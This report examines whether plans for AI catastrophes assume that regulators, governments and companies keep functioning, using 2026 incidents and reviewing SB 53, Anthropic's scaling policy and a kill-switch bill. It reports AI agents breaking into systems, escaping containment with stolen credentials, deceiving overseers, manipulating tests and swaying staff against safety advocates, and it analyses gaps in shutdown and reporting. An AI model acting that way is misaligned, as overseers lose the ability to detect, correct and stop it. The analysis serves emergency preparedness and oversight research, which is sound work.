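# AI catastrophe plans that assume institutions survive, and what financial crises, wars and pandemics show about that assumption

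## What does it mean for a plan to assume that institutions survive?

Governments, AI companies and researchers have drawn up plans for what to do if an AI system causes a disaster. Many of these plans give the decisive steps to institutions, meaning organisations with recognised authority or responsibility in a crisis, such as regulators, governments, courts, central banks, AI laboratories or treaty bodies. For example, a company reports to a regulator, the regulator orders a shutdown, and a court enforces the order if the company resists. The plan works only if each of these bodies can still do its part during the disaster. This premise, which planners don't always state, is the survival assumption. It may well be correct, but that depends partly on the kind of disaster. A town can reasonably count on its fire brigade when it plans for house fires, but an earthquake might disable the brigade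 as well.

An Australian case from 2026 shows how many steps the assumption covers. Early on 19 June, an agent (an AI system that uses software tools to carry out tasks in many steps) was researching medical spending inside OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT. The agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, broke into a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, the agency responsible for the public health scheme Medicare, and retrieved unpublished data. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in parliament, OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August. The team emailed Services Australia on 10 September, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff found the email about 36 hours later, during a daily check of the inbox,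 and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after the email.

The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). The dates mostly support him. News of the breach took 92 days to reach his office, and 83 of those passed before OpenAI sent its email. The news then took another nine days to move through a government that nothing had damaged. Part of that delay is easy to excuse, because the email described a "security vulnerability" and reported no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records, which gave its readers little reason to treat it as urgent.

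Suppose the agent had still been running on 10 September, copying itself onto rented servers, and OpenAI could not stop it alone. Someone at Services Australia would have had to open the email, realize that it described an event still in progress, and find an official with the legal power to order a shutdown. The companies that owned the servers would have had to believe the order and carry it out, and their off switches would have had to work.

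Shutdown switches sometimes fail. On 20 September, an OpenAI research model got out of a restricted training environment. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, but the automatic shutdown did not happen. The run continued for another two and a half hours, until someone stopped it by hand. Stopping the model took about eight times as long as finding out about the escape, even though only one company was involved and it wanted the model stopped.

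### Prevention, response and recovery

A plan can depend on institutions at three stages. Prevention happens before any harm starts and includes testing models and limiting what they can access. Response means trying to stop harm that has begun, and recovery means repairing the damage.

Prevention also needs working institutions, but it needs them in ordinary times, when a regulator that fails can try again. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) compares frontier safety frameworks to fire-resistant building codes, as opposed to fire escapes. These frameworks are the published policies in which AI developers say which dangerous capabilities will trigger which safeguards. The comparison is a good one, since a fire-resistant wall still protects a building when the fire service can't respond. Yet the paper's list of preventive measures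 also includes dedicated channels for developers to report incidents to the authorities. People build these channels in advance, but they help only if someone is there to receive the reports during the emergency. A measure that planners classify as prevention can therefore still depend on the survival of the institutions that respond to emergencies.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) divides response into two steps. Containment stops the incident by cutting off the data centres, networks, robots, factories and electricity that an AI system needs to run and spread. Neutralisation then removes the threat before anyone turns those things back on, because otherwise the restart would restore the conditions in which the incident began. A government therefore has to keep functioning after its first emergency order until neutralisation is complete, perhaps with its own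 power and networks down. More severe emergencies also demand more of institutions. Gruetzemacher's mildest class of response includes automatic kill switches, the next includes emergency shutdowns by regulators, and the most severe includes shutdowns across many jurisdictions. His framework leaves out detection and verification, the stage at which the Medicare email stalled.

Recovery allows more time. A ministry that cannot function for a week can still rebuild a power grid, though the work may take years and needs money, contracts and courts throughout. Gruetzemacher would judge a recovery partly by whether it preserves "continuity of governance", which makes the survival of institutions a goal of recovery as well as a means to it.

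### The five conditions

These plans depend on more than institutions surviving. Services Australia existed throughout September 2026, with its staff, offices and budget, yet the warning went unread for a day and a half. To act in a crisis, an institution needs continuity, information, capacity, integrity and compliance, all early enough to make a difference.

Continuity means that the institution still exists and that the people entitled to decide can meet or have replacements. For example, a safety commission might have five members and need three votes to issue an emergency order. If a plane crash kills three members, nobody can lawfully issue the order, even if the staff know what is happening, the law is clear, the survivors are honest and every company is ready to obey.

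The institution must be able to learn what is happening, which is where the Australian government fell short, and it must be able to send orders that recipients trust. A regulator might phone a data centre with a genuine instruction, and the night manager might hang up, believing the voice was cloned, even though he or she would have obeyed at once if sure of the caller.

Capacity means legal power, staff and tools. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had left a supposedly isolated test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a hub where developers share AI models (ABC News, *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control*, 2026). California already had an AI safety law by then, but the governor had vetoed a broader bill and signed this narrower one, which did not cover the hack (Pho, *California's first AI safety law didn't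 cover the first rogue AI hacks*, 2026). Tools matter as much as statutes: OpenAI had the authority to stop its own model on 20 September, but its automatic shutdown was no help for two and a half hours.

An institution has integrity if neither the source of the crisis nor anyone exploiting the crisis controls, corrupts or infiltrates it. Integrity can fail even when every other condition holds. For example, the head of a regulator might be secretly taking money from the company whose model has escaped, and might order every other company's models shut down while leaving that one running. The regulator would still be in session, well informed, legally empowered and promptly obeyed.

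Finally, compliance means that the people and organisations the institution directs do what it tells them. Compliance is incomplete if, for example, a regulator orders six cloud companies to cut off a model and one refuses because it decides that its customers matter more.

The phrase "in time to matter" applies to all five conditions. A commission that can replace its dead members within a week has enough continuity for recovery, but far too little for an emergency that is over in an afternoon. The conditions are also less separate in practice than on paper. If a law does not cover an incident, the regulator lacks capacity, and it may also lack information because nobody has a duty to tell it anything. A single event can also make several conditions fail at once, which engineers call a common-cause failure.

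Integrity differs somewhat from the other four conditions, because any plan that strengthens them makes a loss of integrity more harmful. An institution that lacks a quorum, news, powers or followers is useless, and people can try to work around it. When it lacks only integrity, its orders still carry the force of law and people still follow them. If a country gives one agency the power to switch off every large data centre, a fast line to the operators, and regular drills in which the operators practise obeying, the agency becomes much better at its job, but also much more useful to anyone who captures it.

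### AI catastrophe and loss of control

An AI catastrophe is harm from AI on the scale of a major natural disaster or worse, whether it comes from misuse, malfunction, loss of control or a seizure of power. This report uses the threshold set by Zhang and colleagues, which is dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage. They note that it fits both the top tier of China's plan for natural disasters and the definition of catastrophic risk in California law. This threshold is lower than the word "catastrophe" suggests, since one bad factory explosion could meet it, and a factory explosion seldom threatens the government that has to deal with it.

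Loss of control is one route to catastrophe, but people use the term in incompatible ways. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by an international group of experts, defines it as one or more general-purpose AI systems operating outside anyone's control, when regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. We use that definition here. Judging by public accounts, neither the Medicare breach nor the Hugging Face hack comes close to meeting it.

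Other definitions of loss of control are much wider. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI refers to humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the safety organisation Apollo Research, point out that this wording arguably covers things that already happen, such as a coding agent wiping a production database after being told explicitly to change nothing. Everyday use is looser still. The Loss of Control Observatory, which collects reports of AI systems escaping users' control, lying or ignoring instructions, recorded more than 300 incidents in July 2026, almost double the June figure, according to The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026). Coping with a few hundred of these incidents a month doesn't show that a regulator could cope with one that meets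 the stricter definition.

People can lose control without a power-seeking AI. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes passively ceding control in its definition of loss of control, while the *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats this separately as over-reliance on AI. A ministry could hand over its decisions bit by bit while keeping all its offices and never having an incident to report. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that humans can also lose control through disruption alone, without any AI gaining it. For example, a system that wrecks a country's communications by accident would leave the government as helpless as one that does so on purpose.

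Experts disagree about how likely any of this is. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that some find loss of control implausible, while others think that outcomes as extreme as human extinction are possible. In February 2026 it judged that existing systems could not yet cause a loss of control. The escapes that summer went beyond the rudimentary laboratory examples available when the report was written. It is hard to say how far beyond, because OpenAI had deliberately removed some safeguards for the test that led to the Hugging Face hack. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, also told the Associated Press that frightening stories help the company raise money.

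### Three levels of severity

Whether institutions survive depends heavily on how far the damage reaches, and three levels are enough to keep the cases apart.

| Level | Reach of the damage | Illustration | Who can help from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious but local harm | One city, company or sector | An AI-run chemical plant leaks gas and kills dozens of people | The national government and the rest of the country |
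| National disruption | Much of one country, including parts of its government | An AI-driven attack takes down a country's power grid and banks for weeks | Other states |
| Damage to many states at once | Several countries and their governments | An engineered pandemic, or an AI system in data centres on several continents that nobody can shut off | Possibly nobody |

Stix and colleagues use another scale, which grades loss of control by how many people it harms, how badly, and how hard the harm is to interrupt, with economic cost as a proxy for all three. The mildest degree, "deviation", covers harm up to about $1.4 billion, a figure they adapted from a US government threshold for events of national importance. "Bounded" loss of control lies above that threshold, and "strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as human extinction. They searched 130 works and found 40 loss-of-control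 scenarios, but only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate a cost. The least costly came to roughly $30 billion and four ended in extinction, so all 12 are well above the $1.4 billion threshold.

Cost, however, is a poor guide to whether institutions survive. A loss of $50 billion spread over a rich country's software firms might leave every ministry working, while an attack on a small state's only government data centre might stop some ministries working and cause far smaller financial losses. The scale in the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* measures how well people can still correct the system, rather than cost or institutional survival. At its level 5, corrective measures no longer work. The last column of the table matters most for the survival assumption, because a plan can still work after losing an institution if an intact one is close enough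 to step in.

### Four questions for any plan

One can find the survival assumption in a plan by asking who must act and by when, what must be true of them, and what happens if they cannot act.

Suppose the whole plan is that the developer notifies the national AI regulator, which orders the model shut down. At least four parties must act: the developer's staff on duty, whoever reads the regulator's messages, the official who can sign an order, and the operators of the servers. What the five conditions require differs from one party to the next. The regulator needs legal power, for instance, while the operators mainly need a way to tell a real order from a forged one. The deadline depends on the harm. Nine days was tolerable for a flaw in a statistics portal but would be far too slow for a system that spreads within hours.

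The one-sentence plan leaves the last question unanswered, so it depends entirely on institutions surviving. A better plan might name a deputy regulator, or a cut-off that works without anyone ordering it. Either would help if it did not depend on the same building, network or person as what it replaces. At OpenAI on 20 September, the automatic mechanism came first and a person was the fallback, which worked because someone was at work that day and could still reach the controls.

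## Which company commitments and reporting laws need a working regulator?

A reporting law needs a working regulator because a report helps only if somebody reads it and can act on it. A company may not need one to test its own model, judge the results and add its own safeguards, but other company commitments can require one. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, now promises to slow down only in circumstances that depend on its rivals, and it would often need an outside authority to find out what those rivals are doing.

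### From a capability test to a safeguard

Frontier safety frameworks consist largely of if-then commitments to apply particular safeguards if a model reaches a dangerous capability. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) explains that an advantage of this approach is that nobody has to predict when a model will reach that point, because regular testing shows when the safeguards are needed. OpenAI's thresholds are its High and Critical risk levels, and Google DeepMind's are its Critical Capability Levels. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) counts both as clear internal triggers for stronger safeguards.

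Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July and was still current in early December, has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns AI systems that could sabotage the organisations relying on them, and one concerns AI that automates research. If tests show that a model could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a known type of chemical weapon, Anthropic has to maintain a set of protections it calls ASL-3. These include filters against dangerous uses, controls on which trusted users can be exempted from the filters, payments to outsiders who find ways round them, and security measures that make the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) harder to steal.

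The research threshold is harder to test. Anthropic will treat a model as past it if its models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five. It will also do so if two years' worth of AI progress happens in one, plausibly because of automation, and progress looks set to accelerate further. For example, if the effective scale of training normally grew ninefold in a year, it would have to grow about 81-fold.

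For any of this to work, the company itself has to meet several of the five conditions, including that its evaluators have honest evidence. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of the research threshold, but conceded that ruling this out was getting harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Anthropic also expects that AI systems may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate tests, and that by the time they can automate research they might be doing much of the analysis behind risk assessments. The model under investigation would then have helped to write the findings, so a laboratory could lose its integrity without any person in it doing wrong.

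Company commitments also depend on someone being willing to stop. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body of trustees, normally learn of the decision afterwards. Their approval is required only when the case for going ahead rests largely on the argument that other companies' models pose much of the risk anyway. Staff can report violations anonymously, and a complaint about the officer must reach at least one board member. Neither the approval procedure nor the governance rules name a stand-in for either decision-maker, which could matter if one were unreachable and the company had only hours to act.

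Finally, the company's systems have to be secure against its own people as well as outsiders. Anthropic recommends that, past the research threshold, developers limit even their chief executives' ability to bypass the rules on using the models. This is sensible, but it fits poorly with a procedure that gives the chief executive half of the final say. The recommendation is also for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not commit to following it if other developers do not.

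The White House has so far concentrated on the companies' internal arrangements too. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed its Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026 (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It may make the signatories more reliable, but it cannot compel a company to stop.

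### A promise to slow down that depends on rivals

Anthropic made a simpler promise in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which said it would neither train nor release a model that could do catastrophic harm until its safeguards had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. Anthropic now says that this commitment applied whatever other developers did. That slightly overstates the old policy's strictness, since Mengesha points out that Anthropic had already said it could lower a safeguard if another developer passed the threshold without one.

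Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, split the commitment into two lists. The first covers what Anthropic expects to do regardless of its competitors. The second covers what the whole industry should do to keep catastrophic risk low, which Anthropic says it cannot promise to follow unilaterally. It argues that if a careful developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, the careless developers would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do useful safety research, which could leave the world less safe.

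The firm promise to delay now appears only in an appendix about competitors, and it covers two situations. In the first, Anthropic has or will soon have a model past the research threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has or is close to having such a model can make a strong argument of this kind. It will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

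If three companies are a month apart and one of them has weak safeguards, neither commitment applies, because Anthropic has no significant lead and not all of its competitors are careful. Anthropic would reply that stopping alone in such a race might do little good, and it may be right. It also says that it would strongly consider pausing in cases the appendix leaves out. But that is much weaker than a promise to pause, and a close race with a careless rival is plausible.

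Even where the commitments apply, they require evidence about other companies' unreleased models, which those companies have good reason to keep secret. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. Mengesha and colleagues add that published thresholds differ substantially between developers, and that nobody has a reliable way to confirm whether a model has crossed one. A regulator with access to every laboratory could supply the missing evidence. Anthropic thinks it would probably be best for third parties to oversee all the relevant developers and judge their safety arguments. In practice, the new promise requires someone with the authority to inspect other companies, in addition to the honesty and competence that the old promise mainly required of the company making it.

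In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), wants legislation to include embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside an AI company with access like that of its employees. Anthropic has begun working with some voluntarily. These evaluators could tell a regulator what is happening in each company, but someone would still have to compare their findings and act on them.

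A company can also slow down without outside help. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model, the first main stage of training, by at least six weeks. It did so mainly to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how well the model's behaviour matches what its developers intend. Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on improving later models. Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, called six weeks "very substantial" among companies that are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay is evidence that Anthropic's management will give up time for safety. But Anthropic chose when to delay and for how long, and had no incident to deal with. Stopping during an emergency, with a rival about to overtake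 it, would be much harder.

### What California requires companies to report

Reporting laws are supposed to involve outsiders when a company's own precautions fail. New York and the European Union have such laws, but California's is especially important because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are headquartered there. California's law, *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations (a hundred trillion trillion).

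Developers in this group with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a frontier safety framework and comply with it. They must describe how they set thresholds and apply safeguards, but the law largely lets them choose what those are. If a company breaks its framework, California's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm O'Melveny. For a company with revenue just above $500 million, that is about 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue. A breach of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* does not necessarily break California law, because Anthropic handles the law's specific requirements in separate documents.

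The reporting duty covers what the law calls critical safety incidents. A developer has 15 days from discovering one to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, which could be a police force or a public safety agency. Four kinds of event count as critical safety incidents:

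- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm. The law defines catastrophic risk by a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage, and in which a model helps to make weapons of mass destruction, commits serious crimes or cyberattacks unsupervised, or evades control.
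- A developer loses control of a frontier model, and death or bodily injury results.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Only the deception clause can apply before anyone suffers harm. If a model breaks out and copies itself across rented servers without deceiving its developer, the developer does not have to report it until somebody is hurt or the damage is enormous. This helps explain how the Hugging Face hack could fall outside the law. It also weakens the 24-hour rule, which, read literally, covers only events that are already critical safety incidents. So a developer that expects its escaped model to kill people the next day may have no duty under SB 53 to warn anyone beforehand.

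California's Office of Emergency Services must review the reports that developers send, but it has no deadline for doing so. The law's reporting section, which the legal database Counsel Stack reproduces in full, makes most further steps optional. The Office or the attorney general may pass a report to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or other state agencies, and must strongly consider the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security when doing so. The section doesn't require the Office to respond to an incident, and it doesn't allow the Office to order a shutdown. The public can't obtain the reports under California's public records law. The Office may also accept federal reporting rules as a substitute for the state's own, including rules that don't require anyone to report to California.

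These terms are reasonable for a law about learning from accidents, because investigators need time to establish the facts and companies will probably be more candid if their reports stay confidential. But the legislature also wrote that timely reports would enable the government to "monitor, assess, and respond effectively", and a report that arrives on the fifteenth day is too late to help the government respond to a fast emergency.

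### A Friday evening in January

Suppose that at 8 pm on Friday 8 January 2027, a Californian developer discovers that one of its models has escaped and is spreading across rented servers, some of which run hospital software. The table shows how late each party could lawfully be told under SB 53 in three versions of this scenario. In all three, any deception is serious enough to meet the legal definition, and damage stays below the catastrophic threshold.

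| Who learns of it | A patient is hurt and more lives are at imminent risk | The model deceived its developer, but no life is at imminent risk | The model escaped without deception and nobody is hurt yet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police or another appropriate authority | Saturday 9 January, 8 pm | No duty to tell them | No duty to tell them |
| Office of Emergency Services | Saturday 23 January | Saturday 23 January | No duty to tell it |
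| Governor and federal government | No deadline for individual reports | No deadline for individual reports | No duty to tell them |
| State legislature | Anonymised annual report, due 1 January 2028 | Anonymised annual report, due 1 January 2028 | No duty to tell it |

The governor would also receive the annual report, which combines incidents and leaves out the names. The table assumes that a warning to the police does not replace the report to the Office. If it does, the Office might not hear from the developer at all.

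In the version with an injured patient, a company that phoned the local police at 7:59 pm on Saturday would have met the first deadline, and could lawfully wait another two weeks before telling the state's emergency office. If the number of copies doubled every day, one copy on Friday evening would become two by the first deadline and about 33,000 by the second.

The developer might well call much sooner, if only because it would want help. But OpenAI knew of the Medicare breach for at least 29 days before telling Services Australia, which gives some reason to doubt this. The comparison is imperfect, because a flaw in a statistics portal creates much less pressure than a hospital emergency.

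The 15 days also run from discovery, not from the incident. If a model escapes unnoticed in November and the developer discovers this in early January, the report is not late until late January. The deadlines apply to filing a report, not to reading it. Developers file through an online portal, which Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* links to. A report that arrives by the deadline on a Saturday night is on time even if nobody opens it until Monday. If the same incident has disabled the state's networks, the company may be unable to file at all.

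### A registry of response plans

Even if everyone in the Friday example hears the news at once, they still don't know what the others will do. The cloud company might wait for a government order while the government waits for technical advice from the developer, and the developer might assume the cloud company has already cut off the servers.

Mengesha, a researcher at the University of Amsterdam, thinks this gap is built into company policies. He says companies concentrate on prevention in these policies, and implicitly assume that it will work and that everyone else will know what to do if it fails. He regards prevention as the best investment against existential risk and doesn't think companies should spend less on it, but he argues that it will sometimes fail even if it is about 99 per cent reliable. For example, if safety depended on 100 independent safeguards, each with a 99 per cent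 chance of holding, there would be about a 63 per cent chance that at least one would fail.

Parts of Mengesha's description need updating. He credits the companies with firm commitments to halt or withhold a model when safeguards are missing, but for Anthropic he cites the 2023 policy, and the current policy attaches more conditions to that commitment. He also overstates in saying that the companies plan only for success, because SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they will identify and respond to critical safety incidents. Neither point weakens his argument much. Anthropic's added conditions make prevention less certain, and one company's description of its own response does not establish when a cloud provider should cut off a customer.

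Mengesha attributes the gap mostly to incentives. A company that prepares for a crisis pays the whole cost, while the benefits are spread across society, so each company prepares too little. Vague plans also give a company more room to negotiate with regulators and competitors than it would have if it published its exact triggers. Uncertainty makes cooperation even harder. He cites experiments in which players could avert a climate disaster if they collectively contributed enough money. When they did not know where the threshold for disaster lay, their contributions collapsed, even though they understood the stakes and preferred to cooperate.

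He proposes that a public authority run a Scenario Response Registry. An independent panel with rotating members would choose the scenarios, such as a model that has copied itself out of its laboratory but cannot improve itself. AI developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would then file plans saying what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority would compare the plans and look for gaps. If two cloud companies each planned to wait for the other to act first, for instance, it could point this out in time to fix it. Companies with good plans might get lighter regulation or access to public computing power, and those that failed to act when their own triggers were met could forfeit a bond.

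Mengesha raises several objections himself. The scenarios might be the wrong ones, companies might file impressive plans that they can't or won't carry out, and everyone might mistake filing a plan for being prepared. Regulated companies could capture the process and narrow the range of threats it considers. He answers the complaint that nobody can guarantee compliance by arguing that an imperfect registry now would be better than a perfect one later, especially when institutions still have so much to learn. He would start small, with a set of scenarios, some willing participants, a reviewing body and regular tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through a simulated crisis.

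I think the registry partly repeats the mistake it is meant to correct, because it too needs a working public authority. But the authority does most of its work before a crisis, when it collects the plans, finds the conflicts and runs the exercises. If it disappeared on the night of an emergency, a cloud company that had read the developer's plan and practised its own would still know what to do. Mengesha would restrict many of the filings to the relevant participants and the authority, which is reasonable because a complete collection would be valuable to an attacker. But if the only copies were on the authority's servers, the participants would lose them just when they needed them. They would need their own copies, preferably offline, and plans that still made sense if the authority never answered.

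## Which emergency plans need a working national government?

Nearly all emergency plans need a working national government. Mengesha's registry would operate mostly before a crisis, but an emergency plan needs people who can make decisions during the crisis, and in most published plans those people work for a national government. The plans differ mainly in which officials they rely on and whether anyone could replace those officials.

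### Raising the alarm

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) examines how well the US federal government could cope with three emergencies: a loss of control, the theft of a powerful model's weights by a foreign actor, and a public model that helps users develop biological weapons. The loss-of-control scenario begins inside a company whose newest AI system makes research about ten times faster. The system is close to being able to deceive its overseers reliably, and the safety team fears that it will soon hack its way out and copy itself to another data centre. The company uses it anyway, because a less careful competitor might build something similar. Some employees are worried enough to warn the government, but they don't know whom to contact or whether anyone would take them seriously.

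Several of the paper's ten recommendations deal with that last problem. Wasil and colleagues want federal officials to interview developers' staff regularly and auditors to work inside the companies. They propose a new federal unit to forecast dangerous capabilities, coordinate the departments and alert national security advisers in an emergency. They also want at least one hotline staffed by people trained to recognise an AI emergency. A hotline like that might have saved Services Australia the day and a half that OpenAI's email spent in an inbox for public tip-offs.

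Suppose an employee calls the hotline at 2 am on a Sunday. Before the system escapes, the operator must recognize that the call is important, the unit must assess it, an adviser must wake the right people, and some department must have the legal power to act. Wasil and colleagues recommend regular drills to test the response and a clearer division of responsibility between departments. Both would help if an official were slow or confused. But none of the ten recommendations provides a replacement for the unit or the adviser if the emergency itself disables them. The recommendation that depends least on the federal government during a crisis is to protect model weights in advance, since good security keeps working even if no official responds.

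The scenario also includes a threat to integrity. The AI system wins the trust of many employees with useful scientific ideas, then helps its allies argue that they should have power and that people who want stronger safety measures should not be trusted. Wasil and colleagues set this inside the company, but officials who relied on the same system for advice could be persuaded by the same arguments.

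A year later, researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, found that governments and companies still had no shared way of analysing a loss of control. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no clear thresholds for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response. The hotline operator could therefore understand the call and still not know whether it described an emergency.

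Somani and colleagues divide the work between governments and developers. Governments would agree on a definition and criteria for detection, track computing resources, and protect whistleblowers. Developers would prepare rapid containment measures and train staff to escalate problems. This makes the plan somewhat less dependent on government, because a well-prepared developer could act before any official replied. However, Somani and colleagues warn that containment may not work if an AI system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects it. The developer would then need help from everyone whose computers the system was using, and a government is the obvious body to organise this help.

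RAND published two more papers that autumn. The first, in October 2025, argued for planning a response to loss of control and offered a starting outline. The second, in November, examined technical options against a rogue AI and concluded that coordination must begin before a crisis.

Britain has a more developed system for emergency planning than most countries, but hasn't yet applied much of it to AI. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, published *Preparing for AI Security Incidents* in September 2025. In 2026 the government assessed all 23 of its national response capabilities and, for the first time, had a team look for flaws in the assessment. Yet Mengesha and colleagues point out that Britain's risk register lists AI as a chronic risk, meaning a long-running pressure rather than a sudden emergency. They add that nobody has named a body to work out what an AI crisis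 would demand across departments. So Britain has not yet fully settled even who must act.

### Passing the problem upwards in China

China can fit AI into the emergency system it already uses for floods, epidemics and industrial accidents. Its Emergency Response Law has four phases: prevention and preparation, monitoring and early warning, response and rescue, and recovery and reconstruction. Zhang and colleagues discuss how frontier safety frameworks could contribute to this system.

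The law requires the county government where an emergency happens to respond at once and report to the government above it. If the county can't control the emergency, a higher government takes over. Officials may also skip a level when they report, if necessary, which partly addresses the problem of someone being unable to act. For example, a county that gets no reply from its city can try the province.

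This works best for emergencies that start in one place. If an AI system is running on rented servers in five provinces, no county is obviously responsible. The law puts an emergency that crosses boundaries under the government above all the affected areas, which here is the national government in Beijing. The system copes well with the loss of a local government, but it has no fallback for the national one, which is most likely to be in trouble in this kind of emergency.

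### A shutdown order in the United States

Few of these plans settle who could order a company to turn off its AI system. In the United States, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would give that power to the Secretary of Homeland Security. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced the bill on 23 July. It was still in committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), although Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended. If it hasn't passed by early January, its supporters will have to introduce it again.

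The bill would require large AI companies to keep the technical ability to stop their models from running, cut off users and shut the whole system down. This requirement would be useful even if the government stopped working, because a company could take these steps without a government order. The rest of the procedure needs officials at almost every step.

| Step | Who must act | Time allowed | What happens if they don't |
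|---|---|---|---|
| Report the incident | The company | 15 days after becoming aware of it | A fine of up to $2 million a day |
| Decide that an incident has occurred and order a response | The Secretary, through the director of the federal cybersecurity agency, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence | No limit | There is no order |
| Obey, and confirm this to the Secretary | The company | "As soon as practicable" | A fine of up to $20 million a day |
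| Check that the company obeyed | The Secretary, through the director | No limit | The bill has no provision for this |
| Rule on the company's request to reconsider | The Secretary, through the director | Five days | The request fails and the order stands |

The last row is the bill's provision for a department that doesn't respond. A company has 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, the order stays in force in the meantime, and the request counts as refused if the department doesn't answer. That is a sensible default for an emergency, but it applies only to appeals. If the department stops responding before it has issued an order, the bill gives nobody else the power to issue one.

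Existing law supplies an acting Secretary when the post is vacant, so the death of one person would not necessarily stop the process. But an attack could leave all four officials alive and unable to reach one another, and the bill has no exception to the duty to consult. It also has no standing instruction for companies to follow if they lose contact with the government.

The power would apply earlier in a crisis than California's reporting law does. Congressman Ted Lieu's press release, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), describes it as a power over systems that can cause catastrophic harm. The Secretary would first have to find that an incident had occurred. Ten deaths or $100 million of damage would qualify, as would an AI system sabotaging a lawful shutdown, hiding its actions from monitoring, or pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.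 In the Friday evening example, the Secretary could probably order the developer to act even if the model had not deceived or injured anyone.

Other parts of the bill are narrower. It covers companies that offer an AI system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year, and it excludes anything that happens during structured testing. Broadband Breakfast notes that the Hugging Face hack, which OpenAI disclosed two days before Lieu and Moran introduced the bill, began inside a test and used a model that OpenAI had not released, so the bill might not cover the event that prompted it. It might not cover Wasil and colleagues' scenario either, because their company uses its dangerous system internally and does not sell it. The Secretary could widen the definitions of the companies and systems covered, but only by making a rule, which takes time.

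An order would also bind the AI company rather than the owners of other computers. If a model had copied itself onto rented servers, its developer could obey within a minute and the copies would still be running. Few cloud companies would meet the bill's definition just because an escaped model was using their machines.

The government could impose the larger fine, $20 million a day, only after giving notice and an opportunity for a hearing. In ordinary times, that fine should persuade most companies to comply. In a severe crisis, a company that wanted to keep its system running might reasonably doubt that the hearing would take place.

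### A task force with 120 days

The White House is working on its own answer through an AI task force called the Super Intelligence Force, which President Trump announced on 4 October 2026. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, heads the group. Its other leaders are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the director of the federal personnel office. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff (Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026)).

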